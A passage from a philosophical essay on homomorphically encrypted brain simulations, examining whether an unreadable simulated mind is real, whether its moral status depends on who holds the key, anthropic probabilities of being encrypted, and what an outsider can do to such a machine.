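| Interpretability in principle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preferences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agency within some environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agency in the outside world | If connected to it | If somebody decrypts the commands | No |

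## Can a mind be real if no feasible examination reveals it?

Suppose functionalism is right, the encrypted machine is simulating John Smith, and somebody has destroyed the secret key. John Smith knows that his hand hurts, and he believes there is a wall behind him. A physicist who had recorded the state of every transistor in the machine would not know about the pain or the belief. Her recording and the published keys together determine both, but deriving them from that information is computationally infeasible.

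John Smith might also know things unrelated to his feelings. If somebody left the secret key or the solution to a very hard mathematical problem on his simulated desk before encrypting him, he could read it. He would then know something the physicist couldn't feasibly extract from a complete description of the machine he runs on. Taylor thinks this has surprising consequences for what reality contains.

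### Reality, physics and mind

In *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, Taylor defines three sets. P contains the possible states of the universe as a finished physics would describe them. M contains the possible states of all the minds in the universe. She focuses mainly on their beliefs, to avoid disputes about whether your red looks like mine. R contains the possible states of reality as a whole, which may include more than physics does. For example, if our universe were running on somebody's computer, the states in R would include facts about that computer, but the states in P might not.

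Two functions start from reality. The function f takes a state of reality and gives its physical state, and g takes a state of reality and gives its mental state. Taylor assumes supervenience, so two states of reality with the same physics must also have the same minds. It follows that there is a third function, h, which goes from physics to mind and satisfies

g(r) = h(f(r)) for every r in R.

The function h can exist and still be hard to calculate. As a toy example, let a state of reality be a pair of prime numbers, such as 59 and 61. Let the physical state be their product, 3,599, and the mental state be the smaller prime, 59. Then f multiplies the primes, g picks the smaller one, and calculating h means factorising 3,599. A number has only one factorisation into primes, so h always has a definite answer. But if the primes are many hundreds of digits long, f and g are still quick to calculate,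 while no known method lets an ordinary computer calculate h in a feasible time.

Taylor infers from the security of the encryption that the real h is infeasible to compute, since a feasible way to read minds off physical states would break the encryption.

This works only if the key is missing from the physical state that h takes as its input. A physicist who knew the state of the whole universe could find a hidden or distant key by testing every short string of digits recorded anywhere against the public key. Even burning the key may not remove it from that state. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that quantum mechanics is reversible, at least on interpretations in which measurement doesn't destroy information. The smoke, ash and light from the fire would then determine what had burned, and someone who knew the state of all of it could in principle calculate backwards and recover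 the key.

Taylor replied that the heat would spread far away, perhaps into a black hole. She added that it shouldn't matter, because John Smith's mental state now can't depend on distant physical states. That is a reasonable reply, but it narrows her claim. What nobody can feasibly do is work out his mind from the machine and its surroundings, and it remains open whether somebody who knew the physics of the entire universe could. (Taylor also considers a machine whose starting ciphertexts arose by chance, so that there was never a key to recover, though she accepts that this is unlikely.)

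### Three options and their costs

Taylor assumes that some process produces experience, and that this process is at least fairly efficient. When you see the result of an enormous computation, such as a newly mined bitcoin, you assume that somebody did the computation. So if getting from the machine to John Smith's experience requires breaking the encryption, she wants to know where in reality that computation happens.

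One option is that it happens nowhere, because even someone with complete knowledge of reality and all its computing power couldn't calculate g efficiently. In the toy version, reality would contain only the number 3,599, with no quick way to factorise it. Taylor calls this "mind exceeds reality". The drawback is that John Smith's experiences start to look only potentially real, like the answer to a sum that nobody has done. She finds this the least intuitive option, though some of her commenters found it the most natural. One saw no reason why knowing the physical state of his brain should make it possible to compute its contents efficiently.

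Another option is that reality has more computing power than physics. Taylor's example is Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid universe that any computer can run. If creatures in that universe sent each other messages encrypted with RSA, they couldn't break the encryption, but we could with a large enough quantum computer. Whatever underlies our universe might likewise be able to break our encryption. Strict physicalism would then be false, and it would be puzzling that we find ourselves in a universe with less computing power than reality could support. The same problem could also arise again if some other encryption were too hard for the deeper reality to break. And a reality that could decrypt John Smith would explain his experience only if it actually decrypted him.

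The remaining option is that reality contains more information than physics. In the toy version, reality contains both primes, while physics contains only their product. Physicists leave out of their basic description anything they could in principle reconstruct from small-scale facts, however long that would take. Taylor suspects that this leaves out some things that are real. She compares reality to HashLife, a program that runs the Game of Life by storing and reusing large patterns, while every cell still follows the ordinary rules. This option requires giving up *reductionism*, the view that the small-scale facts are all there is. It also requires believing in a record of John Smith's states that makes no difference to anything the machine does.

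If Taylor's claim covers only the machine and its surroundings, this option is less dramatic. The light from the burning key carries information that the machine's own state doesn't contain. That information may be enough to recover the key, but it is still ordinary physical information.

Taylor is unsure, but her working view is that reality has either more computing power or more information than physics does. She thinks extra computing power raises the fewest conceptual problems.

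The argument seems to go wrong in her comparison with bitcoin. Mining a bitcoin requires a long search, but nothing in John Smith's history does. The owner started from a plaintext and encrypted it, which is easy, and the machine computes each state from the one before, which is slow but feasible. Only recovering the plaintext from the ciphertext is infeasible, and nobody has to do that for him to think his next thought. One of Taylor's commenters similarly argued that a brain has its own computing power, and that requiring more to make its experiences real seems superfluous.

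### The rainbow

In the comment thread on Taylor's post, the commenter with the most developed objection accepts the argument up to the infeasibility of h but denies that anything follows about reality. The commenter gives the example of a rainbow, whose appearance to an observer is fully determined by the physical state of the air and light. Even a being who knew that state exactly and had a quantum computer, the commenter claims, couldn't in general calculate the appearance efficiently. Yet the observer sees the rainbow, and nobody concludes that its appearance goes beyond physics. According to the commenter, Taylor wrongly treats efficient reconstruction as a test of whether physics determines something.

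Taylor answered that it isn't obvious that the rainbow is hard to reconstruct. The sky contains no encryption, so she saw no reason why a being with complete knowledge couldn't calculate the appearance. If that were infeasible, she said, the rainbow would raise the same problem as the encrypted mind, and she would conclude that appearances in general exceed physics. The objector thought this proved too much, since weather, turbulence, living things and economies would then exceed physics too. Taylor replied that these are hard in a different way. It is hard to predict what a turbulent fluid will do next week, but you can read its present whirls and currents from the positions and speeds of its particles. Working out a small animal's larger features from a cell-by-cell scan would be difficult, but no part of the job clearly takes exponential time.

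She is right about the rainbow. A physicist can trace the light from the raindrops to the eye with modest computing power. Simulating what the observer's brain does with that light would take a great deal of work, but it wouldn't require breaking a code. Encryption is special because it is designed to make reconstruction infeasible, and ordinary macroscopic objects don't obviously provide another example of such infeasibility.

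However, the objector needs only the distinction, which doesn't depend on rainbows. If a hospital loses the key to an encrypted risk score, the ciphertext and public key still determine the score, though nobody can feasibly find it. Few people would conclude that reality must contain a second copy of the score, or a hidden computer that can read it.

Taylor accepts that encrypted facts of this kind exceed physics in her sense, whether or not they are mental. She thinks mental ones deserve more attention because they are harder to dismiss. You could say the lost risk score isn't really there until someone decrypts it, but you can't easily say that about a pain somebody is having. She therefore counts a high-level fact as evidence against reductionism only if it is both infeasible to compute from small-scale facts and observable by somebody. When a commenter pointed out that some facts about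 any computer are beyond that computer's power to work out, Taylor agreed that reality can't efficiently compute everything that is real, but thought beliefs were different because the believer has access to them.

John Smith has access to his own beliefs without anyone calculating h, though. He doesn't decrypt ciphertexts to find out what he believes. If functionalism is right, he has the belief because the machine is in a state that plays the right part in its own later behaviour. He isn't doing the calculation that the physicist fails to do, so his success doesn't show that he has a resource that physics lacks.

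The technical meaning of infeasibility also limits what we can infer from it. For any particular machine, the decryption procedure with that machine's secret key written into it is a short program that reads the mind quickly. When cryptographers call decryption without the key infeasible, they mean that nobody has a practical method that works for keys chosen at random. The difficulty is finding the right program among an astronomical number of candidates, and a lucky guess at the key would remove that difficulty without changing the machine.

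If encrypted minds are possible, then Taylor has shown that even a complete physics and a perfect record of the machine wouldn't let us work out in a feasible time who was suffering. She hasn't shown that the suffering consists of anything beyond the physics. That conclusion would also require the premise that reality must be able to produce every observable fact efficiently from some more basic description, which the objector has no reason to grant.

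### Two descriptions of a black hole

Physicists have come across a similar gap between two descriptions of one system. The *AdS/CFT correspondence* is a conjecture that a universe with gravity and a particular kind of curved space is equivalent to a theory without gravity on the universe's boundary. Every fact about the interior would have a translation on the boundary, and physicists call the translation rules the *dictionary*. The conjecture is unproven and our own universe doesn't have the required shape, but many physicists use the correspondence to study quantum gravity.

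*Computational pseudorandomness, the wormhole growth paradox, and constraints on the AdS/CFT duality* (Bouland, Fefferman and Vazirani, 2019) considers a black hole containing a wormhole that keeps growing for an exponentially long time. It describes boundary states produced by alternating the black hole's natural scrambling with small random disturbances, a design inspired by ciphers. A hundred disturbances allow about 2¹⁰⁰ states, and in a simplified model it takes about 2⁵⁰ steps to tell one of them from randomness. If real black holes behave like the model, nobody can feasibly work out the wormhole's volume from the boundary, although it is easy to calculate from a description of the interior. Bouland and colleagues conclude that either the dictionary translating between boundary and interior is exponentially hard to apply, or quantum gravity can efficiently do things that no quantum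 computer can. Taylor faces a similar choice between an infeasible translation and a reality with more computing power.

The second possibility would violate the *quantum Extended Church–Turing thesis*, the claim that a quantum computer can efficiently do any calculation that any physical system can. In a scenario described by the physicist Leonard Susskind, an observer called Alice jumps into the black hole and quickly sees something that would take exponential time to work out from the boundary. To save the thesis, Susskind proposes in *Horizons Protect Church-Turing* (2020) that it applies only to systems that can still communicate with the boundary, which Alice no longer can. *Constraints on physical computers in holographic spacetimes* (2023) suggests applying it only to observers who can separate, meet again and compare their results. Yoshida argues in *Remarks on Black Hole Complexity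 Puzzle* (2020) that no restriction is necessary, because an infalling observer's own gravity disturbs the black hole and leaves her without a shortcut.

Aaronson connected the problem to encrypted minds in his 2022 post on black holes, after realising that he had misunderstood a later version of Susskind's scenario. In that version, Alice has a quantum state that encodes the boundary description of another universe, and she wants to know what is inside a black hole there. (It can't be her own universe, because the state would have to describe Alice holding it, and so would contain endless copies of itself.) She uploads her brain to a quantum computer, which inserts her into the encoded universe and lets her fall into the black hole. The simulated Alice sees what is inside, but getting her answer out of the simulation would take exponential time, and if somebody ran the simulation backwards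 to release her, she would forget the answer.

The physicist Daniel Gottesman gave Aaronson a version without black holes. Alice has some homomorphically encrypted emails and the public key, but not the secret key. She uploads her brain, encrypts the upload with the public key, and has a computer run it together with the emails. The simulated Alice reads the emails inside the encrypted computation. Aaronson suspects that few people would consider this a real challenge to the thesis, because from the outside only an ordinary computation has happened. To say that anything more has happened, you have to adopt the simulated Alice's point of view, and then, he writes, "we're no longer talking about physics but about philosophy of mind".

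Aaronson and Taylor start from nearly the same case, but Taylor looks for something in reality to account for what the encrypted person knows, while Aaronson adds nothing to physics and leaves open whether that person knows anything. Aaronson told a commenter that if there is nothing it is like to be the simulated Alice, then all we've done is a huge and pointless computation.

Aaronson conceded in the comments that the analogy between black holes and encryption is imperfect, because he couldn't think of anything in the dictionary that corresponds to a secret key. *Holographic pseudoentanglement and the complexity of the AdS/CFT dictionary* (Akers, Bouland and colleagues, 2024) addresses this difficulty by using quantum homomorphic encryption to build a translation rule that is completely public but still hard to reverse, although its security fails if someone has several copies of the encoded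 state. The rule lets you efficiently act on the hidden state without being able to read it, much as an outsider can flip a bit in John Smith's brain without learning what it was.

For any two shapes of space, such as one with a black hole and one without, Akers and colleagues also constructed toy boundary states that no efficient method can tell apart. The difficulty of translation may therefore extend well beyond the insides of black holes. *Quantum complexity in gravity, quantum field theory, and quantum information science* (2025) lists related results, including one showing that it is exponentially hard to decode what is inside a black hole from the radiation it gives off.

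These results support the rainbow objector. Physicists who accept the correspondence think the boundary state completely determines the wormhole, however long the translation takes, so the boundary theory isn't missing an ingredient. They therefore already accept, in a case that doesn't involve minds, that a complete description can fix a fact that no feasible calculation would reveal. The comparison is limited because the dictionary connects two physical descriptions, while the function h has to connect physics with experience, and nobody knows how to write h down even for an unencrypted brain.

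### A claim that nobody can check

A commenter on Aaronson's post asked whether he should grant moral patienthood to an encrypted mind if a short key exists but he could never find it, perhaps because the people who generated it provably destroyed it.

A moral patient's interests count for its own sake, which suggests that John Smith's status depends on what he is like, not on what anyone can find out about him. Suppose somebody encrypts John Smith in agony, starts the machine and destroys the key. If John Smith's interests counted only while others could feasibly check on him, his torturer could make the torture harmless by destroying the key. The torturer would also remember whom he had encrypted and in what state, so somebody can know a fact that no feasible examination of the machine would reveal.

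If no feasible examination can reveal John Smith's mind, that limits what he can demand of a particular outsider and may excuse her mistakes, but his interests still exist. One objection is that a claim *on others* has to be something they can recognise, because a duty that nobody can know about can't guide what anyone does. This has some force for duties that depend on his condition at a particular moment. Nobody can reasonably blame an outsider for failing to comfort him when his pain got worse. But other duties don't require that knowledge. The torturer knew everything he needed to know to fulfil his duty not to start the machine.

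By contrast, a machine set up with Regev's sham public key has no hidden fact and nobody in it. An outsider who doesn't know the machines' history can't tell it from the one running John Smith, so she has the same reasons for caution about both. But only tampering with the machine running John Smith could hurt somebody.

Unlimited computing power wouldn't answer every question about John Smith either. It would reveal the plaintext, including his screams and his report that his hand hurts. Somebody who thinks experience requires living tissue would read it and still deny that anyone was in pain.

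## Does the answer depend on who is looking?

Only some of the people who come across an encrypted simulation may have the key. Some may be certain that they are conscious and not simulated, while others may be unable to rule out that they live in an encrypted simulation themselves. These differences might suggest that the machine contains a moral patient for some observers and not for others.

The answer could depend on who is looking in three ways. John Smith's moral status might itself vary, so that he matters when the keyholder is looking but not when someone else is. Or his status might be fixed, while different observers have different evidence about it. Or moral status might be relative to values, in which case two people could agree about everything that happens in the machine and still disagree about whether he counts.

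### Two people at one machine

Suppose a technician and a cleaner work the night shift in the room where the machine runs. The technician has the secret key and checks every hour on John Smith, who is having supper tonight with his simulated wife. The cleaner has never heard of John and sees an old computer processing what look like random numbers on a disk that somebody wants back. If moral status varies with the observer, wiping the disk kills a moral patient if the technician does it but not if the cleaner does.

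Almost everyone who believes in digital minds will agree that the technician would be killing somebody, because, as Taylor argues in *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, encryption with the key nearby is just another layer of software. But the key is in the technician's pocket, so it is also near the cleaner, who only lacks possession of it.

If John Smith is a moral patient only relative to someone who has the key, then a technician who wants him dead can ask a cleaner without the key to wipe the disk, and the cleaner will not be killing anyone. If she first reads him the key, the same act becomes a killing, unless he forgets the key before he wipes the disk. If they press the button together, a single deletion both is and isn't the death of a moral patient. These verdicts differ even though John Smith's simulated supper ends in the same way each time.

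A moral patient's interests count for its own sake, and that definition doesn't include an observer. Always adding "for the technician" or "for the cleaner" would avoid the contradiction, as you might say that a door is on her left and on his right, but it wouldn't fit the definition. It also wouldn't help anyone decide whether to forbid wiping the disk, because the rule would have to cover both employees.

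The technician and the cleaner differ in how much they are to blame. A demolition worker who knocks down a house without knowing that somebody is asleep inside has killed the sleeper, though he may have a complete excuse. The cleaner is in the same position. The technician may also have duties that the cleaner lacks, for instance if she promised before the scan to look after John Smith. Such a duty wouldn't affect his moral status, just as parents' special duties to their own children don't lower the moral status of other children.

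Moral status need not depend on the observer even when ciphertexts, like those of Wegloop and Vach, decrypt with two different keys. Suppose one keyholder finds John Smith in agony, and the other finds him on a beach. If both readings fit every gate, the natural verdict is that the machine is running two simulations. Wiping it would then end both, whichever key you had. A commenter raised the possibility of two keys in the discussion of a forum post on the ethics of encrypted computations by Tamsin Leake, head of research at the AI alignment organisation Orthogonal. In the post, a superintelligence finds a planet running an encrypted computation. The commenter thought that an adequate theory of experience should let us examine a two-key computation directly and decide whether anyone in it is suffering.

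### Different evidence

*Why digital minds could be a big deal* defines two terms that separate moral status from evidence of it. An AI moral patient is an AI system that matters morally. A digital mind is a system for which there is enough evidence of moral patienthood to make it worth treating as a moral patient. If that means the evidence a particular person has, the machine may be a digital mind relative to the technician's evidence but not the cleaner's, without any change in John Smith.

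The commenter on Leake's post who raised the two-key case also saw no real difference between an encrypted program and any program you didn't write, since either way you don't know what is going on. The reply was that you can often work out parts of an unfamiliar program, much as you can guess some of a long Dutch text without knowing the language, but you can't guess any of it once someone has encrypted it with a strong cipher. The cleaner wouldn't understand an unencrypted simulation either, but he could learn to.

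A person and her copy can have different evidence. Livengood, a commenter on Taylor's post, considers an observer who can either stay in ordinary reality or enter the encrypted computation. Suppose the technician loses the secret key and, like Alice in Gottesman's version of the black-hole puzzle, encrypts an uploaded copy of herself, which joins John Smith's simulation. The copy can ask him how he is, while the technician outside learns nothing. Livengood wonders whether the two should count as equivalent observers, since they start with the same memories and values but only the copy knows that John Smith is well.

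### Different values

Two colleagues who have the key and accept integrated information theory can agree that John Smith feels nothing and still disagree about whether he is a moral patient. If they disagree because only one of them thinks that preferences matter without experience, decrypting more of the simulation won't resolve it.

In an online debate about giving AI systems moral weight, one participant wrote that moral patienthood is "a fact relative to one's values", not something people grant. The writer whose essay they were discussing replied that this is true within a single ethical system, but that people sometimes have to choose between systems, and every system is best by its own standards. The arguments over slavery and votes for women were partly about whom to include. He thought it natural to describe the outcome of such arguments as a decision to grant moral weight.

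It is debatable whether this makes morality relative. In another discussion, somebody imagined a function that takes an agent's values and psychology and returns what that agent should do, with different results for humans and aliens. He argued that this falls short of relativism because the same function would be correct for everyone. Another person replied that the function can't be objective if its results differ. In either case, the key isn't one of the function's inputs. If the technician's values imply that John Smith matters, they still imply it when the cleaner is alone with the machine. So even if moral status depends on values, that is no reason to think it depends on who has the key.

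### Arguing from your own case

Someone who is sure she is conscious has evidence that doesn't come from watching behaviour. She knows that at least one physical system, her own brain, contains experience without looking as if it does.

Answering this question may not require thinking about brains. A commenter on Leake's post imagined that our universe lies inside a black hole in a larger one. The inhabitants of the larger universe could not find out whether life here contains more pleasure than pain, but your headache would still hurt.

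Somebody who can't rule out being inside an encrypted simulation can argue more directly. Nothing would look encrypted to him, and he wouldn't notice even if each of his seconds took three hours outside the simulation. Suppose he has a toothache. If he is in an encrypted simulation whose key is gone, then at least one such simulation contains a moral patient, namely him. He therefore has a strong reason to reject any principle on which his toothache would stop mattering if someone outside destroyed the key.

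A person with a toothache who says he can't rule out being in an encrypted simulation is describing his own ignorance, which doesn't prove that an encrypted mind can be conscious. Someone convinced that encrypted simulations feel nothing could conclude from the same toothache that he isn't in one. The argument shows only that, for all he knows, an encrypted mind can be conscious, but that is enough to make it look rash to be certain otherwise.

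His toothache also can't tell him how common such minds are. Suppose a thousand encrypted brain simulations are running, and either all of them contain somebody or only one does. Whoever asks himself whether he is conscious, and finds that he is, would find the same thing in either case. (On one view of probability, which comes up below, the fact that he exists at all favours the larger number.)

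In an older forum debate, one side claimed that a superintelligence could run a computation and discover that it produces experience, since it would have the experience only while running it. A critic asked how the superintelligence could rule out that the computation produces experience only in combination with some non-physical fact, F, which holds for the superintelligence but not for you. The technician's encrypted copy faces the same problem at supper. She knows that *she* still feels things, but John Smith might lack F. F is hard to take seriously when both of them run on the same gates under the same key, but her own experience doesn't rule it out.

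Now suppose the only observer is a maintenance robot with no conscious experience. It can study neuroscience, human testimony and the simulator's circuit, but it can't start from "I feel things, so a physical system can". *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (McClelland, 2024) implies that the robot would still be about as well placed as a person to judge how many encrypted machines contain somebody. The paper argues that verdicts on artificial consciousness should rest on solid scientific evidence, not intuition, and that such evidence is hard to come by. It holds that those who think consciousness needs biology and those who think the right functions are enough both overestimate what the evidence shows, so agnosticism is the only justifiable position.

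A philosopher who doubts that she has experience, because she thinks the notion is confused, still has whatever state makes her wince and reach for an aspirin. If that state is what matters about pain, she can ask whether John Smith has a state that plays the same role, and functionalists will say that he does.

The robot may also have a moral standing of its own. Mogensen argues in *Once More Without Feeling* that an agent can be autonomous (roughly, able to govern itself) without being a *welfare subject*, a being whose life can go well or badly for it. He also argues that this autonomy can still merit respect. If he is right, the robot can argue from its own case after all: its choices merit respect although it feels nothing, so the same could be true of somebody in the encrypted machine. Like the argument from the toothache, this shows that such a case is possible but not how common it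 is.

### Can an intuition be evidence about the machine?

Many people have the intuition that nobody can be suffering in a machine that looks random to the whole world. Others find it obvious that John Smith is still there. The discussion of Leake's post includes a test meant to dismiss intuitions of this kind. You ask whether the supposed fact could have affected whether you have the intuition. If the fact is immaterial and can't influence your thoughts, you would have had the same intuition whether it was true or false, so under this test you should ignore the intuition.

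The test applies equally to both intuitions about John Smith, but taken literally it is too strict. Tomorrow's sunrise hasn't caused your belief that the sun will rise, but the belief is well founded because the earth's rotation explains both. Similarly, the torturer who encrypted John Smith in agony needs no signal from inside, because he knows what he put in. A belief needs some reliable connection with the fact, which a shared cause can provide. A conclusion drawn from the machine's history and a well-supported theory of mind might have that connection, but a bare intuition about random-looking numbers does not.

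Someone replied that causation can never overrule data, because nobody observes causation. You start with how things seem to you, for example that a red line is moving. You interpret this as rising pressure and predict that the boiler will explode. You may be wrong about the boiler, or even about there being a red line, but the experience comes first and the physics is an interpretation of it. On this view, it is a mistake to start with the physics and use it to decide which experiences to take seriously.

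This reply protects your conviction that your tooth hurts. If experience were immaterial and had no effects, you would have to ignore that conviction under the causal test, which is absurd. (A functionalist avoids the problem because she thinks the pain is a physical state that causes the conviction.) But the reply doesn't protect intuitions about the machine. "Nobody in there feels anything" is an interpretation, like "the boiler is going to explode", rather than a datum like the moving red line, so it needs support.

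### How likely are you to be encrypted?

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that you are one of the observers you might have been. Suppose you are one of a hundred conscious observers whose experiences are too similar for any of them to tell which one they are. Ninety-nine live in encrypted simulations and one has an ordinary brain. If you think you are equally likely to be any of them, the chance that you are in an encrypted simulation is 99 per cent.

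The reasoning is harder when you don't know how many observers there are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named two rival rules. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in your *reference class*, the set of observers you might have been. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you also treat your own existence as evidence, so a hypothesis becomes more likely in proportion to the number of observers like you that it implies.

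Suppose you know there are ninety-nine encrypted simulations and one ordinary brain, and at first you think encrypted minds are as likely to be all conscious as all unconscious. The two rules give very different results.

| Probability | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted minds are conscious, before you know which observer you are | 50% | 99% |
| You are encrypted | 49.5% | 98% |
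| Encrypted minds are conscious, after you learn that you have the ordinary brain | 1% | 50% |

Under self-sampling, if ninety-nine out of a hundred conscious observers were encrypted, having an ordinary brain would be unlikely. A technician who was certain that she was not in a simulation could therefore conclude, without examining the machines, that encrypted minds almost certainly feel nothing. But this conclusion depends on including encrypted minds in her reference class. If she includes only people with ordinary brains, having one is no surprise, and the probability that encrypted minds are conscious stays at 50 per cent.

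Under self-indication, anyone who doesn't yet know which observer they are should be nearly certain that encrypted minds are conscious, and more certain the more machines there are. Neither rule uses any information about how the machines work. The same calculation would apply to ninety-nine toasters if you started with even odds that they had experiences like yours.

It is also unclear who belongs in the class. Even if encrypted simulations feel nothing, the simulated John Smith still carries out the steps of this reasoning and says that he is conscious. The class could therefore include everything that reasons in this way, or only those that also have experiences. The maintenance robot could use only the wider class.

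One of Leake's commenters rejects the whole exercise, arguing that whether simulated minds have experiences is a question about whether to include them in the reference class, and that no reference class is valid. The commenter holds that who you are and when "now" is are primitive facts that no reasoning can explain. On this view, you should consider a simulated mind conscious if you think it ethically relevant to reason from its perspective, and otherwise not, and this can only be a stipulation.

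The first half of this is a serious position. Perhaps you could never have been somebody else, in which case "99 per cent" isn't the probability of anything. The figure may still be useful for setting a policy, because if all hundred observers bet that they are encrypted, ninety-nine of them win. The second half doesn't follow. If every perspective is primitive, then John Smith's perspective, if he has one, doesn't depend on what the technician stipulates, just as her toothache wouldn't stop if he stipulated that she was unconscious.

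### What the length of the key costs

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of Aaronson's talk proposed weighting observers by *description length* instead of equally. An observer's description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that picks out that observer, and each extra bit halves the weight. The proposal was meant to explain, among other things, why you needn't worry about being a *Boltzmann brain*, a brain that forms for a moment by chance out of random particles. Locating a Boltzmann brain takes far more bits than deriving your own brain from the laws of physics. On this proposal, an encrypted mind is conscious, but its weight falls exponentially with the size of the decryption key.

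With a key of 128 bits, each encrypted observer gets a weight of 2⁻¹²⁸ and the ordinary one a weight of 1. The chance that you are among the ninety-nine is then

99 × 2⁻¹²⁸ / (1 + 99 × 2⁻¹²⁸) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻³⁷,

or about 3 in 10³⁷. With the 16,384-digit key of the integer scheme it would be about 1 in 10⁴⁹³⁰, even though that key is meant to provide the same level of security.

But description length doesn't depend on how long a program runs. To pick out John Smith, you can replace his key with the instruction "try every key in order until one fits the public key, then decrypt with it". This hardly gets longer as the key does, and the public key adds no length if it is part of the machine you have already had to locate. The instructions may be no shorter than a 128-bit key, but they are much shorter than a 16,384-bit one. The penalty therefore stops growing once the key is longer than the search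 program.

If the public key is missing, you may be able to derive it from the evaluation key, though Livengood is unsure whether this is always possible and thinks it depends on the scheme. You can usually search for the secret key without the public key. When the evaluation key contains the secret key encrypted under itself, you can look for a number that decrypts this copy to that same number. Otherwise, you can look for a key that decrypts the ciphertexts into a working brain, though a program that recognises brains will take more bits to write.

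Another short description of the key is where and when it was stored. Even if the key no longer exists, it was once in the memory of some device. Picking out one atom-sized region of the observable universe during one nanosecond of its history takes about 460 bits, however long the key is.

To get a penalty that keeps growing, you have to count running time as well. The computer scientist Leonid Levin defined a measure that adds one bit for every doubling of the running time. Writing out a 128-bit key adds 128 bits, and so does finding it in 2¹²⁸ steps, so either way the weight is back to roughly 2⁻¹²⁸. For the integer scheme, the search penalty now depends on the running time of the best attack and hardly at all on the number of digits in the key. At 128-bit security, that attack also takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If P = NP and the encryption turned out to be easy to break, most of the penalty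 would vanish, and you would have to think it far more likely that you were encrypted.

It isn't clear why the time needed to break the encryption should count, since the machine never has to break it. The penalty measures how hard it would be for an outsider to read the encrypted observer, so it brings back a graded version of the idea that a mind has to be feasible to find. You could instead count the time the machine takes to run the simulation. If encryption makes a simulation ten thousand times slower, each encrypted observer gets a weight of one ten-thousandth, and the chance that you are encrypted is about 1 per cent. That chance can therefore be 99 per cent, 1 per cent or 3 in 10³⁷, depending on what you count.

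### Does a longer key make pain matter less?

If the weight is only the chance of being a certain observer, it affects what you should expect but not how bad that observer's pain is. Similarly, your low chance of winning a lottery doesn't make the prize any smaller for the winner.

Elsewhere, Leake distinguishes values about what the entire cosmos should be like from values about the kind of places one's own future selves will inhabit. If somebody were about to copy you into a hundred machines, giving the encrypted ones a low weight might reassure you about your own future. But the wish that nobody be tortured anywhere is a value about the cosmos, and John Smith's torture goes against it however unlikely you are to be him.

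The contributor who proposed the weights seems to have meant something stronger, because he thought that larger computers running the same program contain more consciousness, since they are easier to locate. If the weight measures how much experience there is, it should discount moral importance too. Larger chips would then make the pain worse, and a torturer could halve the harm he did by adding one bit to the security level of the encryption, without changing anything that happens in the simulation. It would take about 3 × 10³⁸ encrypted victims to matter as much as one unencrypted victim.

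The proposal gives negligible weight to a reading of a rock as John Smith, because that reading needs a table as long as his whole history. This is an advantage, since you don't have to draw a sharp line between real minds and invented ones. But Chalmers's conditions already exclude the rock, and they do so without giving less weight to the encrypted machine for being hard to read.

Leake also argues that when an aligned AI divides up the future, it should weight moral patients' wishes by the power they would have had if things had gone more fairly, not by the power they happen to have. John Smith has no power over anyone outside the simulation. If that shouldn't reduce his share, it is hard to see why the strength of his encryption should.

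If you think there is a one in ten chance that encrypted minds feel anything, you can reasonably give John Smith's possible pain a tenth of the weight you would give to certain pain. You would drop that discount if you became certain that he was in agony, whereas someone who discounted his pain because the encryption was strong would still have to discount it.

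## What can an outsider do without the key?

An outsider who thinks John Smith may be in pain can control the machine's power supply and memory, and can usually change the hidden data too, but she can't feasibly find out whether any of this has helped him. The table assumes that functionalism is right and that the simulation contains somebody.

| Act | Effect on the inhabitants | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
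| Let it run | Their lives continue, good or bad | No |
| Slow it | Nothing they could notice | Yes |
| Pause it and keep the state | Nothing they could notice | Yes, while the stored data last |
| Copy it and run both | There may be twice as many of them | Only by stopping one |
| Rewind it to an earlier state | They lose everything since then and live it again | Only if she kept the later state |
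| Delete it | Their lives end | No, once the last copy is gone |
| Search for the key | None, unless somebody finds it | No, once somebody has it |
| Alter ciphertexts at random | Probably damage | Only if she kept the earlier state |

### Running, slowing and pausing

Even if an outsider leaves the machine alone, hardware errors can corrupt the simulation of John Smith's life. Cosmic rays and ageing parts occasionally flip a bit in any computer, and an encrypted simulation is especially exposed because it takes so long and uses so much memory. *Reliability Analysis of Fully Homomorphic Encryption Systems Under Memory Faults* (Rajagede and Solihin, 2025) estimates that a memory fault is 100 million to a billion times as likely as in the same computation on plaintext. In its experiments, flipping one bit of the stored data before a single operation made the decrypted result wrong every time.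 *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (Mu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that flipped bits inside the processor, where an error can also crash the program or do nothing. About 22 per cent of these flips corrupted the result without warning, because a corrupted ciphertext looks as random as a sound one.

An outsider can guard against such errors without the key. The operations involve no randomness, so she can run each one twice and repeat it if the two ciphertexts differ. Mu and colleagues found that with this check, fewer than one fault in a thousand corrupted the result without being detected, but the running time doubled. Checksums, which quickly test whether an operation's output is consistent with its input, did almost as well and added about 15 per cent to the running time.

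If the outsider runs the machine at half speed, John Smith shouldn't notice, because his heartbeat, his thoughts and his kitchen clock all slow down together. If what matters is how long a pain feels, an hour of pain is no worse for him when it takes two hours outside. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, questions that assumption, arguing that we know of no account of felt length on which it is plausible. If length by an outside clock mattered instead, encryption itself would make pain much worse by slowing the simulation. With a ten-thousandfold slowdown, a one-minute headache would last nearly a week.

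In an online discussion of Mogensen's paper, a commenter imagined two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one at twice the speed of the other. It is hard to see why the slower brain should suffer more when both have the same thoughts about the pain. Slowing a processor's clock also usually just adds waiting time between steps, so a slow run is much like a run with many short pauses.

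John Smith wouldn't notice a pause, because the machine computes the next state from the last one saved, and that state contains no record of how long it was stored. He could finish a sentence a thousand years after starting it without noticing a gap. He would find out only if the simulation received news from outside. A long pause could still frustrate his wishes about the outside world, such as a wish to hear from his real daughter.

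To restart John Smith, the outsider needs the ciphertexts, the circuit and the evaluation key. In the smallest secure setting that Rajagede and Solihin describe, one byte encrypted on its own fills 262,144 bytes. At that rate, his 120 terabytes would become about 31 exabytes. If each ciphertext held 8,192 bytes, the total would be about 4 petabytes. A scheme with bootstrapping would need more space.

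### Copying, rewinding and deleting

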